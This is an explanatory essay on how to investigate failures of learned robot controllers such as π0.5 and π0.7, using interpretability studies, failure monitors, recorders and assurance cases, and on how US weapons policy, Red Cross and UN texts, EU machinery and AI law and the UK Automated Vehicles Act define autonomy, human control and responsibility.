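Here *t* runs from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict the difference *x₁ − x₀* from the mixture, the images and the instruction. If a demonstrator turned at 30 degrees per second and the random number was −10, the difference is 40. When the robot runs, there is no demonstrator, so the network has to estimate the difference. π0.7 takes five steps, adding a fifth of its estimate at each one. If the estimate stays at 40, the number goes from −10 to −2, 6, 14, 22 and 30. With the same images, a different random start can produce a different movement.

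Conventional software stores its estimate of the gap beside the pallet separately from its scores for the possible routes, so an investigator may find that the robot misjudged the gap but chose a sensible route given that estimate. Training adjusts a vision-language-action model to produce the right movements, but does not require any particular group of parameters to represent the gap or a route's score.

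Gammelli and colleagues describe a spectrum from structured software to designs in which a single model handles perception, planning and control together, and add that combining the two approaches is often useful. π0.7 is not completely opaque, because engineers can record its immediate goal in words, the pictures it generates and its commands. The planner for a pavement robot in *WayTrace* (2026) produces a written reason along with a command such as "Turn left at the end of the path". A company could easily log both, but a plausible written reason may not be what determined the command.

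### Looking inside the network

*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) noted that there had been relatively little research on interpreting the neural networks that control robots. Mechanistic interpretability means working out how a network's internal computations cause its output. Several studies from 2026 have tried this on vision-language-action models.

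In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it runs, while a simulated robot did one task. They then replaced the model's activations with the recorded ones while it faced a different scene and instruction. If the recorded activations represented something like "pick up the cup", the robot should have looked for the cup in its new position. With the model π0.5, the robot instead followed the recorded task's path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. The rate was lower for two other models, at 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA and 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5.

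They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm. When they moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position and inserted the activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper on the wrong block or on nothing. Without the inserted activations, it went to the new position, so the result does not show that the robot normally ignores what it sees. It suggests that part of the network stores movements as places in the workspace, which may explain why such models often fail when someone moves an object slightly. An investigator could then ask how widely the objects' positions varied in the training data, which somebody chose.

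When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent under the normal instruction. The test had only 30 trials, and Ai and colleagues report that the newer π0.7 follows unusual instructions much better. Even so, a supervisor's command such as "don't leave the kerb" should probably go to a separate stop mechanism rather than into the network as text.

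Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions given to π0.5 and a newer GR00T model, N1.7, and measured which layers of the network affected the commands. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene made surprisingly little difference.

They also compared a slow, exact measure of a layer's effect with a quick approximation. The correlation between the two was 0.946 for GR00T but 0.089 for π0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. An investigator who used only the quick method on π0.5 could blame the wrong part of the network.

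### Detecting a failure and explaining it

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the kind of explanation an accident report needs. In its example, a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. Nobody can tell from video whether the network misjudged the bowl's position or started closing the gripper too early.

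The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment. A feature gets a name, such as "gripper near bowl", only if it is active almost exclusively when that description is true, and it keeps the name only if this also holds in new episodes. If "about to close" is active while "near bowl" is not, the method reports that the network was about to close the gripper too early. A language model then turns the pattern into a short note.

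The table shows how well this worked. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

| Test | Detecting a failure (AUROC) | Notes with the right type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | About a third |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.89 to 1.00 | 15 of 48 |
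| π0.5, real arm placing a pot and lid | 0.70 | 3 of 8 |

In simulation, the monitor is very good at detecting that something is wrong, but the notes usually misidentify the problem. They are no more accurate than a mechanical rule that uses the same information. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their list of named concepts, which covers too few stages of the tasks, so a longer list might help.

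The main results for the real arm were too uncertain to rule out chance. Operators stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so the monitor had little failing behavior to detect. However, one variant of the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures in the pot task, with one false alarm.

The features' names can also mislead. When Ahmed and colleagues forced individual features to activate in OpenVLA, the arm moved as the name predicted for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, the arm moved along the predicted axis but in the opposite direction. The features evidently affect movement in both models, but an engineer cannot infer from a correct name how a feature will move the arm.

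Simpler monitors flag problems without trying to explain them. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), trained only on successful runs, estimates task progress from a model's activations and raises an alarm when it departs from what is expected. *ActProbe* (2026) monitors only the commands, partly because outsiders can't see the activations of closed-source models. Better interpretability research won't remove that obstacle, because it comes from the owner's refusal to give access.

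Grant, Wulff, Ahmed and their colleagues all studied robot arms handling objects, mostly in simulation or on recorded data. It is unclear whether their methods would work for a delivery robot at a busy kerb. For now, an investigator could treat their results as leads to test, but not as proof of why a robot did something.

### Recorders, transparency levels and assurance cases

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the robot's internal state, so that investigators could establish what happened and why. The name is unfortunate because "black box" also means a system whose inner workings are hidden, which is the problem the recorder is meant to address.

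For the delivery robot, an ethical black box could show when the cyclist appeared on camera, what the software commanded and what the supervisor saw and did. It would not by itself explain the network's output, but it could make experiments possible. If the company has kept the images, the instruction, the exact version of the model and the random starting numbers, engineers can rerun the same moment with the cyclist erased from the images and see whether the command changes. If it does not, her presence in the images made no difference to the command. Engineers can run this test without being able to read the network's parameters, but edited images can look artificial, and the network may react to that.

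Event data recorders in cars store less. American ones have typically recorded speed and braking twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator extended this to 20 seconds at ten records a second. These data show whether a car braked, but not what its software detected. A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping requires another kind of recorder, which logs when the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over or was overridden. Its log can establish who was supposed to be driving, but not whether the driver had a fair chance to respond.

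IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, a low level requires little more than good documentation, while a higher one requires a way to ask the robot why it just did something. A city could require a certain level when it buys robots. The standard doesn't set the level a particular robot needs, and a high level is not evidence that the robot is safe. The explanations can also be wrong. In Ahmed's OpenVLA test, about two thirds of the notes misidentified the type of failure.

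An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some important property such as safety. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report on a workshop where six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what such a case should contain for an autonomous robot. Their list includes:

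- explicit assumptions about the robot and its surroundings
- tests in simulation and in the real world
- evidence about how the robot behaves when something fails
- evidence that operators can intervene
- a demonstration that the safety system is independent of the AI.

Independence is especially useful with a learned controller. One of the workshop's examples is an inspection robot for radioactive areas, with a separate program that monitors its behaviour and corrects violations of safety rules. Engineers use mathematical methods to verify that program. A delivery company could similarly put a small, readable program between the network and the wheels to block any command to leave the kerb without approval. The company could then argue that, whatever the network does, the robot won't leave the kerb without approval as long as the program can tell where the kerb is.

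An assurance case records what developers believed before an accident and why, so it helps in judging what they should have foreseen. But the case may be wrong. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an official review found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case. People had assumed that an aircraft with a long record must be safe, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

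### The case for leaving the box closed

People often rely on things they can't explain. In a 2019 article on black-box decisions in medicine, the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Careful trials can show that a treatment helps even if its mechanism is unknown. A regulator could likewise reasonably approve a robot because it performs well.

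Engineers can also use behavioural tests to compare models with very different internals, including closed models. *SidewalkBench* (2026) tests models that navigate urban pavements by camera. The best one had 0.68 failures per 100 metres, or about seven on a one-kilometre delivery, and nearly all the models had trouble with complex pedestrian behaviour and gestures. Engineers can conclude from that failure rate, without inspecting the network, that even the best model isn't ready to make such a delivery alone. Behaviour is a better guide to a model's readiness than to a robot's level of autonomy, because failures are usually visible, while a supervisor's power to intervene may not be.

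A safety record can provide stronger evidence once robots are in use. If a robot makes a serious error at a proportion *p* of crossings, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent crossings is

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)*

If serious errors occur at a rate of *p* per crossing, the chance of seeing none in *n* crossings falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. To show with 95 per cent confidence that serious errors occur at no more than one crossing in 100,000, a company would need 300,000 crossings without a serious error. A fleet of 2,000 robots that each make 20 crossings a day would make that many in about a week.

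Deaths are rarer, so comparing death rates takes much more data. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than American drivers. At Waymo's current four million miles a week, that would take a little over a year.

These calculations assume that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Strictly, a new version of the software needs a new record, and good results in Los Angeles in June are weak evidence of how a robot will perform in Chicago in January. The choice of measure also matters. Serve Robotics' robots needed a third fewer interventions, which may mean that they get into less trouble, but an intervention count isn't an accident count.

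A victim can also get compensation without explaining the network. Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for harm even if nobody was careless. For example, someone who keeps a tiger is traditionally liable if it attacks, and the victim does not have to explain why it did. If the same rule applied to delivery robots, the cyclist would only have to show that the robot caused the fall. The company would have a good reason to find the fault, since it would pay for the next accident too.

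Product liability is usually less generous to victims, because they must show that the product was defective. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive explicitly covers software and allows courts to presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Opacity can therefore shift the burden of proof on these points from the victim to the manufacturer.

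Part of the defence is that people are black boxes too. Driving examiners judge candidates by watching them drive, and courts infer what people intended from what they did and said. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977, based on psychological experiments, that people often give sincere but mistaken explanations of their own behaviour. Zerilli and colleagues concluded in 2019 that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people may be a double standard.

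This is right about explanations, since we should not require a perfect account of a robot's inner workings when no driver could give one of their own. It is less convincing about testing. The examiner knows a lot about people in general, including that someone who stops for ten cyclists will almost certainly stop for an eleventh in a different jacket. Grant and colleagues describe models that succeed at over 90 per cent of benchmark tasks but fail when somebody moves an object a few centimetres. A short test therefore supports a much weaker conclusion about a network than about a person. A network also has designers who could have built it differently and whose choices can be questioned, unlike the development of a driver's brain.

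### What outside evidence leaves open

Even if the company tested the delivery robot thoroughly, kept a good safety record and paid the cyclist promptly, the people affected could still have questions.

| Question | Can tests, safety records and strict liability answer it? |
|---|---|
| Was the robot safe enough for roads like this? | Largely, if the company tested this version in similar conditions |
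| Who pays the cyclist? | Yes, once it is clear that the robot caused the fall |
| Will it happen again? | Partly, because a failure rate gives the frequency but not the cause |
| Should anyone have expected it? | Partly, because bad results are a warning only to those who saw them |
| Could anyone have prevented it? | No, this depends on who could change the design, the route or the staffing |
| Does anyone deserve blame? | No, payment under strict liability is the same for careful and reckless companies |

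Questions about prevention and blame depend mostly on documents and testimony, so an unreadable network is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The hardest case is an accident that careful people did not foresee. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that responsibility then lies with the people who decided to delegate the task to the machine. They include those who designed and approved it and those who put it to work on the day. They remain responsible even though they had no control at the moment of the accident, because they chose to give up that control.

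Porter separates being responsible in this sense from deserving blame. The people who delegated the task deserve blame if they were negligent or if the purpose did not justify the risk they imposed on others. A team that tested its robot for a year could therefore be to blame for an accident it could not have predicted, if the robot's only benefit was getting people lunch slightly faster. Some readers will find this standard too harsh, particularly for a junior engineer with no say in whether to deploy the robots.

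The standard seems fairer for the company's leaders. They may not have known that the robot would leave the kerb in front of this cyclist, but they knew that nobody could fully explain how its network chose when to leave a kerb. They could have considered that when deciding where to send the robot and whether to put a simpler program between the network and the wheels.

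## How do laws and weapons rules define autonomy and human control?

A legal rule has to settle some questions before an accident happens, including which machines it covers, which decisions it leaves to a person and who is responsible for the result. Weapons policy, machinery law and vehicle law define autonomy differently, so a delivery robot with the same supervisor would be autonomous under some definitions and not under others.

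### The American directive on weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is a policy for the US armed forces, first issued in 2012. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition covers only the control loop that ends in an attack, and mainly the choice of target. Taking off and navigating by itself does not make a drone an autonomous weapon.

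Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". It may still track the target, time the shot and home in without help. If the weapon selects the target while an operator watches and can stop it, the directive classifies it as autonomous but "operator-supervised". A weapon with a person on the loop is therefore still autonomous, and it counts as semi-autonomous only if a person in the loop selects the targets.

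Designers of both kinds must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but it requires that operators have training, a display they can understand and a clear procedure for switching functions off. The weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. A delivery robot's supervisor has similar protection when an approval at the kerb lapses after five seconds. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for the operator to think.

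Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and senior approval again before use in the field. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt from senior review if they target equipment. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were doing something close to this, so the exemption covers a setting in which supervision has already failed.

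The directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. It doesn't single out one of them to answer for a wrongful death, and a victim couldn't sue under it because it is an internal policy, not a law. Breaking Defense quoted a statement at the 2023 release that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

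The wording may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon had already approved new targeting principles in April. They describe future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, depending on which decisions count as critical.

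### What "select" and "engage" leave open

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation cited in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators directed the drone towards the station, and its onboard software then picked the specific object to strike, apparently propane tanks. If the target was the station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to aim, but if the target was the tanks, the software selected it. The directive defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets", but it gives no rule for how large an individual target can be.

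Target groups raise a similar problem. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a hypothetical in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may search for single tanks, or whether the commander's selection still covers them.

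Some arithmetic shows how quickly such a selection goes stale. If the tanks can move at speed *v*, then after time *t* they may be anywhere in an area of

*A = π(vt)²*

At 30 kilometres an hour, they could be 1 kilometre away after two minutes, which makes the search area about 3 square kilometres. After 20 minutes they could be 10 kilometres away, and the area is about 314 square kilometres. A delay ten times as long makes the search area a hundred times as large, so other people's vehicles are more likely to be in it.

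The two definitions also use different verbs: an autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous one *is intended* to engage only those an operator has selected. A weapon could fit both definitions. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, according to Just Security, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Under the directive, most such cases depend on intention, because a weapon avoids the senior review as semi-autonomous only if none of its modes is meant to be autonomous. A change of orders could therefore make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous without any change to the machine.

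This makes claims about actual use hard to check. In 2021 a UN report described Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this. The autonomy of Russia's V2U drone is also uncertain. Just Security cites reports that the drone can find, choose and attack a target by itself. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded true autonomy of this kind, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

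"Engage" is no clearer, because the directive never defines it. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, may fly for a long time before it strikes. The person who launched it decided that an attack could happen, but perhaps not when or against whom.

CSIS also asks where the weapon system ends. Suppose a command program combines reports from many sensors, chooses a target and assigns a drone to it. An inspector who examined the drone alone would find nothing autonomous about it, because it attacks only what it is told to attack. CSIS proposes to count as an autonomous weapon any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets once somebody activates it. This fits the directive's logic, since no operator selected the target. But it could also cover much planning software, some of which only makes recommendations, so the definition would still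 need to specify when a recommendation that nobody examines becomes a selection.

### The Red Cross position and the UN group's text

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention once activated. According to its 2021 position, the weapon's sensors detect characteristics such as heat, shape or speed, and it strikes when these match a stored *target profile*. The person who activates the weapon knows the profile but doesn't choose the particular object, or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

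The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, its 2021 position recommends limits on the kinds of target, the duration, the area and the situations of use, along with human supervision and a way to intervene in time. It holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks bear the legal duties and cannot pass them to a machine.

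States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. As of March 2026, international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The convention's group of governmental experts had been working on one. Its 2025 draft described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify and/or select" a target and engage it, without human intervention in carrying out those tasks. The draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines terms from the American wording and from that of its critics.

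In September 2026 the states in the group agreed on the basic elements of a definition, according to Outlook India. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that they also reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide its legal nature.

States argue over the definition partly because it determines what a treaty would forbid. A broad definition includes weapons that armies have owned for decades. Israel's Harpy, which has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, and the guns that defend ships against missiles arguably meet the American definition. A narrow definition can exclude almost everything. In a 2018 paper, China said the characteristics of autonomous weapons include that nobody can terminate them once they have started and that they learn and develop beyond human expectations. A weapon that its operator can stop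 would not fit that description, though the Pentagon would still call it autonomous.

They also disagree on whether new law is necessary. The existing law of war applies to these weapons and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. But the Red Cross says those rules are hard to follow when nobody can predict or limit a weapon's effects.

### What the November 2026 conference decided

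The convention's Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to early on Saturday, 21 November. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a measure.

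The compromise gives the expert group two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations refused to accept the verb "negotiate", and the conference's president said they had agreed on "develop" instead, as Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate.

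No international rule yet specifies who must be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. Commanders and operators remain subject to the ordinary law of war, and states to the ordinary rules on state responsibility.

### Europe's supervisor for mobile machines

Civilian law has got further. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, defines autonomous mobile machinery as having an autonomous mode in which all essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator" in the machine's travel and working area. This refers more to fast protective loops, such as stopping for a person, than to choosing a route. A machine that moves outside a fenced zone needs devices that detect people, animals and obstacles where these create a risk. The regulation would probably cover a pavement robot too slow to count as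 a motor vehicle.

The regulation also creates the role of *supervisor*, a person responsible for overseeing the machine, possibly from a distance and not necessarily all the time. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and an alert when a dangerous situation requires intervention. The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

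For the delivery robot, these rules would settle who controls several functions. A supervisor could halt the robot in front of the pallet of bricks, but one who picked "take the gap" from a screen might be doing more than the supervisory function allows. The company would then need to show that the robot, and not the supervisor's choice, kept the manoeuvre safe. The requirement for an active link also creates a problem at road crossings, because a robot that loses its connection halfway across should not simply stop there.

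The manufacturer must assess the risks and show that the machine meets the safety requirements. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, these requirements include staying within a defined task and space and recording data on safety-related decisions. The manufacturer must be able to show this data to the authorities. The regulation gives the supervisor a role but doesn't make that person liable for accidents, so compensation depends on other laws.

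### The EU AI Act and human oversight

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which a recital explains as some degree of independence from human involvement. The Act sets no threshold or scale for autonomy, so the word does little to distinguish one robot from another. The definition depends more on whether the system *infers* how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A robot that follows a fixed list of turns would probably not qualify, while one with a learned controller would, even if a person approved its every move.

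The Act is more specific about human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are close to what the research on supervision supports, although the Act doesn't specify how many seconds an overseer should have or how many robots one person may watch.

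The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. In 2026, lawmakers postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Whether these duties would apply directly to a pavement robot's obstacle detection depends on how the Act interacts with the machinery rules. Either way, the provider and the deployer must answer to the authorities, and the employee at the screen has no separate liability under the Act.

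### Britain's answer for a car with nobody in charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has the most exact definition of the group. A vehicle travels autonomously if it is "controlled not by an individual but by equipment of the vehicle" and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". Control means control of the vehicle's motion, so choosing a destination doesn't count.

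Under the second condition, a British car is not autonomous if a person is watching and ready to stop it, whereas an American weapon under the same supervision can still be autonomous. The difference makes sense given the purpose of each rule. The Pentagon wants senior officials to examine any weapon that can choose its own target, while the British Act has to set out when a driver may stop watching and stop being liable for the driving. Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe shows why the British distinction matters. Rafaela Vasquez's job was to monitor the road and intervene, so the Uber test car was not travelling autonomously by the British definition.

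The Act then names who answers in each situation.

- An **authorised self-driving entity**, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for making sure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The authorities can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. Giving false safety information, or withholding it, is a crime.
- A **user-in-charge** sits where a driver would and can take control, but isn't driving. This person has immunity from offences that arise from how the car drives itself, and must be ready to take over when the car requests it with enough warning.
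- A **licensed operator** takes responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys that have no user-in-charge.

Injured people have a separate route to compensation under a 2018 Act. When an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has said it intends to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

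All this helps the victim without anyone having to explain a neural network or decide whether the car "chose" anything. It depends on an official having authorised a particular vehicle, with a named company responsible for it, before the accident. The Act was written for road vehicles, not pavement robots, but a city could copy the idea by refusing a permit to any delivery robot without a licensed operator.

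The table applies the definitions to the delivery robot in two arrangements. In both, the robot chooses its own way round obstacles. The weapons rules and the British Act apply only by analogy, with the choice of route standing in for the choice of target.

| Rule | Supervisor watches constantly, ready to stop it | Supervisor looks only when alerted | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Approving officials, commanders and operators, for their own parts |
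| Red Cross position | Autonomous | Autonomous | People who plan, decide on and carry out the attack |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Autonomous | Autonomous | Manufacturer |
| EU AI Act | An AI system if it infers its outputs | The same | Provider and deployer |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Driver in the first case, authorised entity and licensed operator in the second |

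### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

Naming someone as responsible for a system doesn't ensure that this person, or anyone else, had influence over what it did. The demand for *meaningful human control* addresses this problem by requiring, roughly, that people keep enough influence over a system to answer for what it does. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase into the weapons debate in 2013.

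The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their own actions. On that account, responsibility depends on whether the process behind an action responds to reasons and is the person's own, not on whether the person could have done otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these two requirements to systems made up of people, machines and institutions.

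**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts change in a way that gives these people good reason to want different behaviour, the system's behaviour should change too. The system doesn't need to understand the reasons. For example, a smoke alarm tracks people's wish to survive a fire as long as it sounds when there is smoke.

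**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Some of the reasons at stake at the pallet of bricks are easy to list.

| Human reason | Fact that should change what the robot does | Does it track the reason? |
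|---|---|---|
| The customer wants a hot meal | One route takes ten minutes longer | Yes, if the planner counts delay |
| Nobody wants a cyclist to fall | A cyclist approaches from behind | Not if no camera faces that way |
| A wheelchair user needs the pavement | The robot is about to wait in the only gap | Only if designers gave blocking the gap a cost |

Adding a supervisor with a joystick doesn't necessarily improve the second row. If the video doesn't show the road behind, the supervisor can't respond to the cyclist either, so the system of robot and supervisor still fails to track the reason that matters most. A robot with a rear camera and no supervisor might do better. The theory differs from the ordinary idea of a person in the loop because it treats direct control as neither necessary nor sufficient.

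Tracing can fail even if every individual is competent. If the engineer who set the kerb threshold and the manager who decided the staffing don't know about each other's choices, and the supervisor knows about neither, nobody can understand the whole risk. The company could fix this by requiring a release manager to review both choices before a new street opens, and by telling that manager clearly that they are responsible for the decision. A signature would not be enough unless the manager could understand what they were signing.

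A robot can pass one test and fail the other. If an engineer designs a robot to shove pedestrians aside, knows exactly what it does and accepts the blame, the robot passes tracing but fails tracking. A robot that behaves well on every street may pass tracking but fail tracing if nobody still at the company understands it.

### Is the phrase too vague to verify?

Critics object that almost anyone can claim to have meaningful human control. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof argued in 2016 that the phrase attracted wide support partly because it had no agreed meaning, so states with incompatible aims could all endorse it. The United States has preferred its own standard of "appropriate human judgment", which is no more precise. According to Just Security, the United States said in 2016 that this standard was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

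Flexible standards aren't unusual in law. Nobody can list every form of careless driving, yet courts apply the standard of reasonable care every day, and their decisions gradually make it more specific. This defence of flexible standards is stronger for delivery robots than for weapons, because a city has inspectors and courts, while evidence in war may be secret or fragmentary. An inspector can count missiles, but might not be able to tell from examining an Altius whether its operator will have to approve the next strike.

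In *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) tried to make the theory usable for engineers by proposing four properties. First, designers specify the morally significant situations in which the system may operate. Second, humans and the machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other. Third, people's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, the system's actions are explicitly linked to the actions of responsible humans.

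Parts of this can be checked. To test tracking, a city could stage 300 crossings and vary one fact at a time, such as whether a cyclist is coming and from which side. The robot should stay at the kerb whenever the cyclist would have to swerve. To test tracing, an inspector could ask the release manager to explain, without help, what the robot does when its view is blocked and how many robots each supervisor has. Passing these tests would not prove meaningful control, and people can disagree about the pass mark, but a company could certainly fail them.

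Deciding whose reasons count is harder. The customer wants speed, residents want a clear pavement and the company wants to save money. In 2020, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed arranging reasons by how closely they connect to the action, from a driver's immediate intention to the aims of designers and society. This helps describe a conflict but doesn't settle it, because somebody still has to decide which reasons take priority. It is easy to put a cyclist's safety ahead of prompt food delivery, but harder to decide how many minutes a robot may block a narrow pavement.

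### Control spread over design, planning and use

People who want a human decision at the moment of attack worry that, if control can come from designers and planners, a government could release a weapon for a month and claim that humans had already exercised control in the laboratory. An engineer who chose a target profile two years earlier couldn't know that a school bus would have the same heat signature as a truck.

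Merel Ekelhof, who studied how armed forces plan attacks, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that control over an attack is already spread across many people. The pilot of an ordinary fighter may drop a guided bomb on coordinates that intelligence officers found, lawyers reviewed and a commander approved. The pilot may never see the target and may know little about it. Most of the people who exercise control are therefore outside the cockpit. Her account is persuasive as a description, and it also explains why a rule that only requires a person to fire the weapon could achieve very little.

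Not every way of spreading control is necessarily acceptable. In Ekelhof's example, people choose a particular target shortly before the attack, and somebody can cancel if the situation changes. With a broad target profile, the last human judgement may concern a class of objects and come long before the strike. Limits on duration and area, which the Red Cross recommends and the American directive requires in a looser form, help ensure that the facts behind that judgement still hold when the weapon strikes. Based on the figures for scattered tanks, a selection that expires after two minutes leaves a hundredth of the area left by one that expires after 20 minutes.

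Spreading control also lets each person blame someone else, as the people around the Uber car could. Tracing partly addresses this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person who understands what the whole system can do, so a dozen people who each understand a twelfth of it are not enough. For a large weapon program or a city-wide robot fleet, that may be more than any one person can manage, and critics could fairly call the condition unrealistic. It could also be read as a reason for the owner of an overly complicated system to restrict where it operates until someone understands it well enough to answer for it.
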